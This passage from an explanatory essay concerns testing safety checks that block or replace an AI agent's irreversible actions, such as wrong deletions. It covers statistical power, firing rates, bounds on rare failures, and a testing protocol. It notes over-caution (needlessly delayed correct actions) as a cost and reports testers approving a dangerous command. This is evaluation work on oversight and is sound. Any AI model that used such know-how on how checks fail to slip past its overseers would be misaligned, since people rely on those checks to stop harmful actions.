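Sethi found an extreme case with the small model Qwen2.5-3B in MiniHouse, a text-based household simulation. The check reworded the prompt three times and replaced the agent's proposed action if fewer than half of the new answers matched it. In 30 episodes, agreement separated successes from failures almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.990, but the agent succeeded in the same 11 episodes with and without the check. In a larger run of 90 episodes, the agent succeeded in 33 either way, and the check used 4.32 times as many model calls.

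Sethi's formula needs to change for irreversible actions. It would give no credit to a check that blocks a wrong deletion and asks a person, because the check has repaired nothing yet, even though its purpose was to prevent the deletion. A company should count the wrong deletions that the check prevents and the correct ones that it delays. It shouldn't subtract one count from the other, because a ten-minute delay doesn't cancel out a lost customer.

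### Whether the test could have shown anything

A check that only replaces or blocks wrong actions can't help more often than the agent makes mistakes. Sethi uses this limit to work out in advance whether an experiment can succeed, and one of the paper's own comparisons fails that test.

In that comparison, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered 60 grade-school math problems and got four wrong, so even a perfect check could have corrected only four answers. If a check has no real effect, each changed result is equally likely to be an improvement or a setback, and four changes would all go the same way 12.5% of the time by chance. Researchers usually want that figure below 5%, which takes at least six changes in the same direction (3.1%), so no check could have shown a significant improvement in this comparison.

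The same arithmetic applies to deletions. If 2% of an agent's proposed deletions are wrong, a test of 300 will include about six wrong ones, and a check would have to catch all of them to reach six catches. A check that catches half of the wrong deletions would need a test of about 600 to catch six on average, and it would still catch fewer than six in nearly half of such tests.

Smaller improvements take many more tasks to detect. With 60 tasks, an experiment would detect a real gain of five percentage points only about 8% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes 157 tasks, and detecting a gain of one point takes 800.

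### How often the check fired

The math comparison had a second flaw. Three of the methods Sethi tested could overrule the model's proposal, but none did so on any of the 60 problems. All three still appeared to raise accuracy from 93.3% to 95.0%. The whole gain came from one problem, which the model answered differently when asked twice with identical settings at temperature zero. If Sethi had looked only at the success rates, ordinary run-to-run variation would have looked like a small benefit.

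On the household tasks, the same three methods changed the model's choice in 1.3 to 4.3% of decisions. Together, they turned three failed tasks into successes. Methods that only sampled several proposals and took a vote did the same for those three tasks and two others.

Every evaluation of a check should report its firing rate, the share of decisions in which it flagged something. If the check never fires, the experiment has tested the agent without a check. A check that fires on 1% of decisions has about a 55% chance of never firing in a test of 60 decisions. A check that fires on half of all deletions may prevent many mistakes simply because it stops so much work.

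A fair test compares a caution rule with stopping the same share of actions at random. Mehta's unanimity rule barely beat random stopping for Gemini 3 Pro.

### When failures are rare

Suppose an agent with a new check makes 300 test deletions and none of them is wrong. The company can't conclude that the error rate is zero. If the true rate were 1%, the agent would still get through 300 deletions without a mistake about 5% of the time. More generally, after $n$ trials without a failure, the highest rate that remains plausible at the usual 95% level is

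$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

An agent that completes 300 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as about 1%. If it makes 10,000 deletions a year, that could mean 100 wrong ones. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

The formula assumes the trials are independent, which repeats of the same situation are not. Sethi's 90 episodes with no changed outcome covered only 26 distinct arrangements of rooms, objects and goals, so Sethi uses 26 in the formula. This gives an upper limit of 10.9%, instead of the 3.3% that 90 would give. Similarly, running one test deletion 300 times shows how the agent behaves in that situation but very little about how it behaves in others.

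Comparing two low error rates takes even more data. If a check lowers the rate from 1% to 0.5%, a company that splits its decisions evenly between agents with and without the check would need about 4,700 decisions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Replaying logged decisions is cheaper. Suppose the company runs the check on 100 past proposed deletions that turned out to be wrong and 400 that were right. If the check flags 50 of the wrong ones and 20 of the right ones, it catches roughly 40 to 60% of errors and raises false alarms on roughly 3 to 8% of correct deletions. The company also needs to know how often the agent is wrong, which it can measure during ordinary use. The logs identify only the errors that somebody noticed, so having people review a random sample of supposedly successful deletions would help find the others.

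### A protocol for testing a check

A company could combine these lessons as follows:

1. Before the test, write down which actions count as irreversible, how many draws the check makes and when it stops the agent. Small choices made afterwards can change the result. In one of Sethi's runs, keeping the 30 most confident of 50 answers gave 100% accuracy, but eight answers tied at the cutoff, and a different order among them could have lowered it to 96.7%.
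2. Estimate how many errors the test will contain. If there are too few for a working check to show a benefit, add cases or choose harder ones.
3. Build the cases in pairs, as AgentAbstain does. Include some in which the user has already approved the exact action, and some that the agent should complete by a safer route.
4. Run the agent on a disposable copy of the system, several times per case, with the check switched off and then on. Use the model, scaffold and settings that will go into service.
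5. Score each run from the log of attempted calls and the resulting changes to the data. Read the agent's final message as well, and compare it with the log.
6. Report the irreversible errors, over-caution, cost and firing rate together.

The last step might produce a table like this one, which uses the invented figures from the expected-loss example. Of 2,000 proposed deletions, 40 are wrong. A check costs $0.30, and a reviewer costs $20 per case and is always right.

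| | No check | Draw again, ask at an alarm | Ask at random | Ask every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong deletions carried out | 40 | 20 | 38 | 0 |
| Right deletions delayed | 0 | 98 | 116 | 1,960 |
| Firing rate | 0% | 5.9% | 5.9% | 100% |
| Cost of checking | $0 | $2,960 | $2,360 | $40,000 |

Asking every time would score best on the first row, and having no check would score best on each of the others. The check catches 20 wrong deletions, while asking at random equally often would catch about two, so the draws do help. But the test included only 40 errors, so the true share that the check catches could be from about 35% to 65%, and the company should report that range next to the 20.

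The result would be more believable if real staff replaced the always-right reviewer. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command, so reviewers should face realistic requests, in realistic numbers, without knowing which ones are planted.

The company should repeat the test whenever the provider changes the model or somebody changes the tools. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suggest comparing two versions by counting how many tasks go from unreliable to reliable and how many go the other way. When they made their task instructions more explicit, the GPT-5 agent gained 48 more reliable tasks than it lost. When they made Qwen's decoding deterministic, it lost 20 more than it gained. An update that fixes ten kinds of deletion and breaks ten others leaves the average unchanged, even though staff have stopped watching the ten that used to work.
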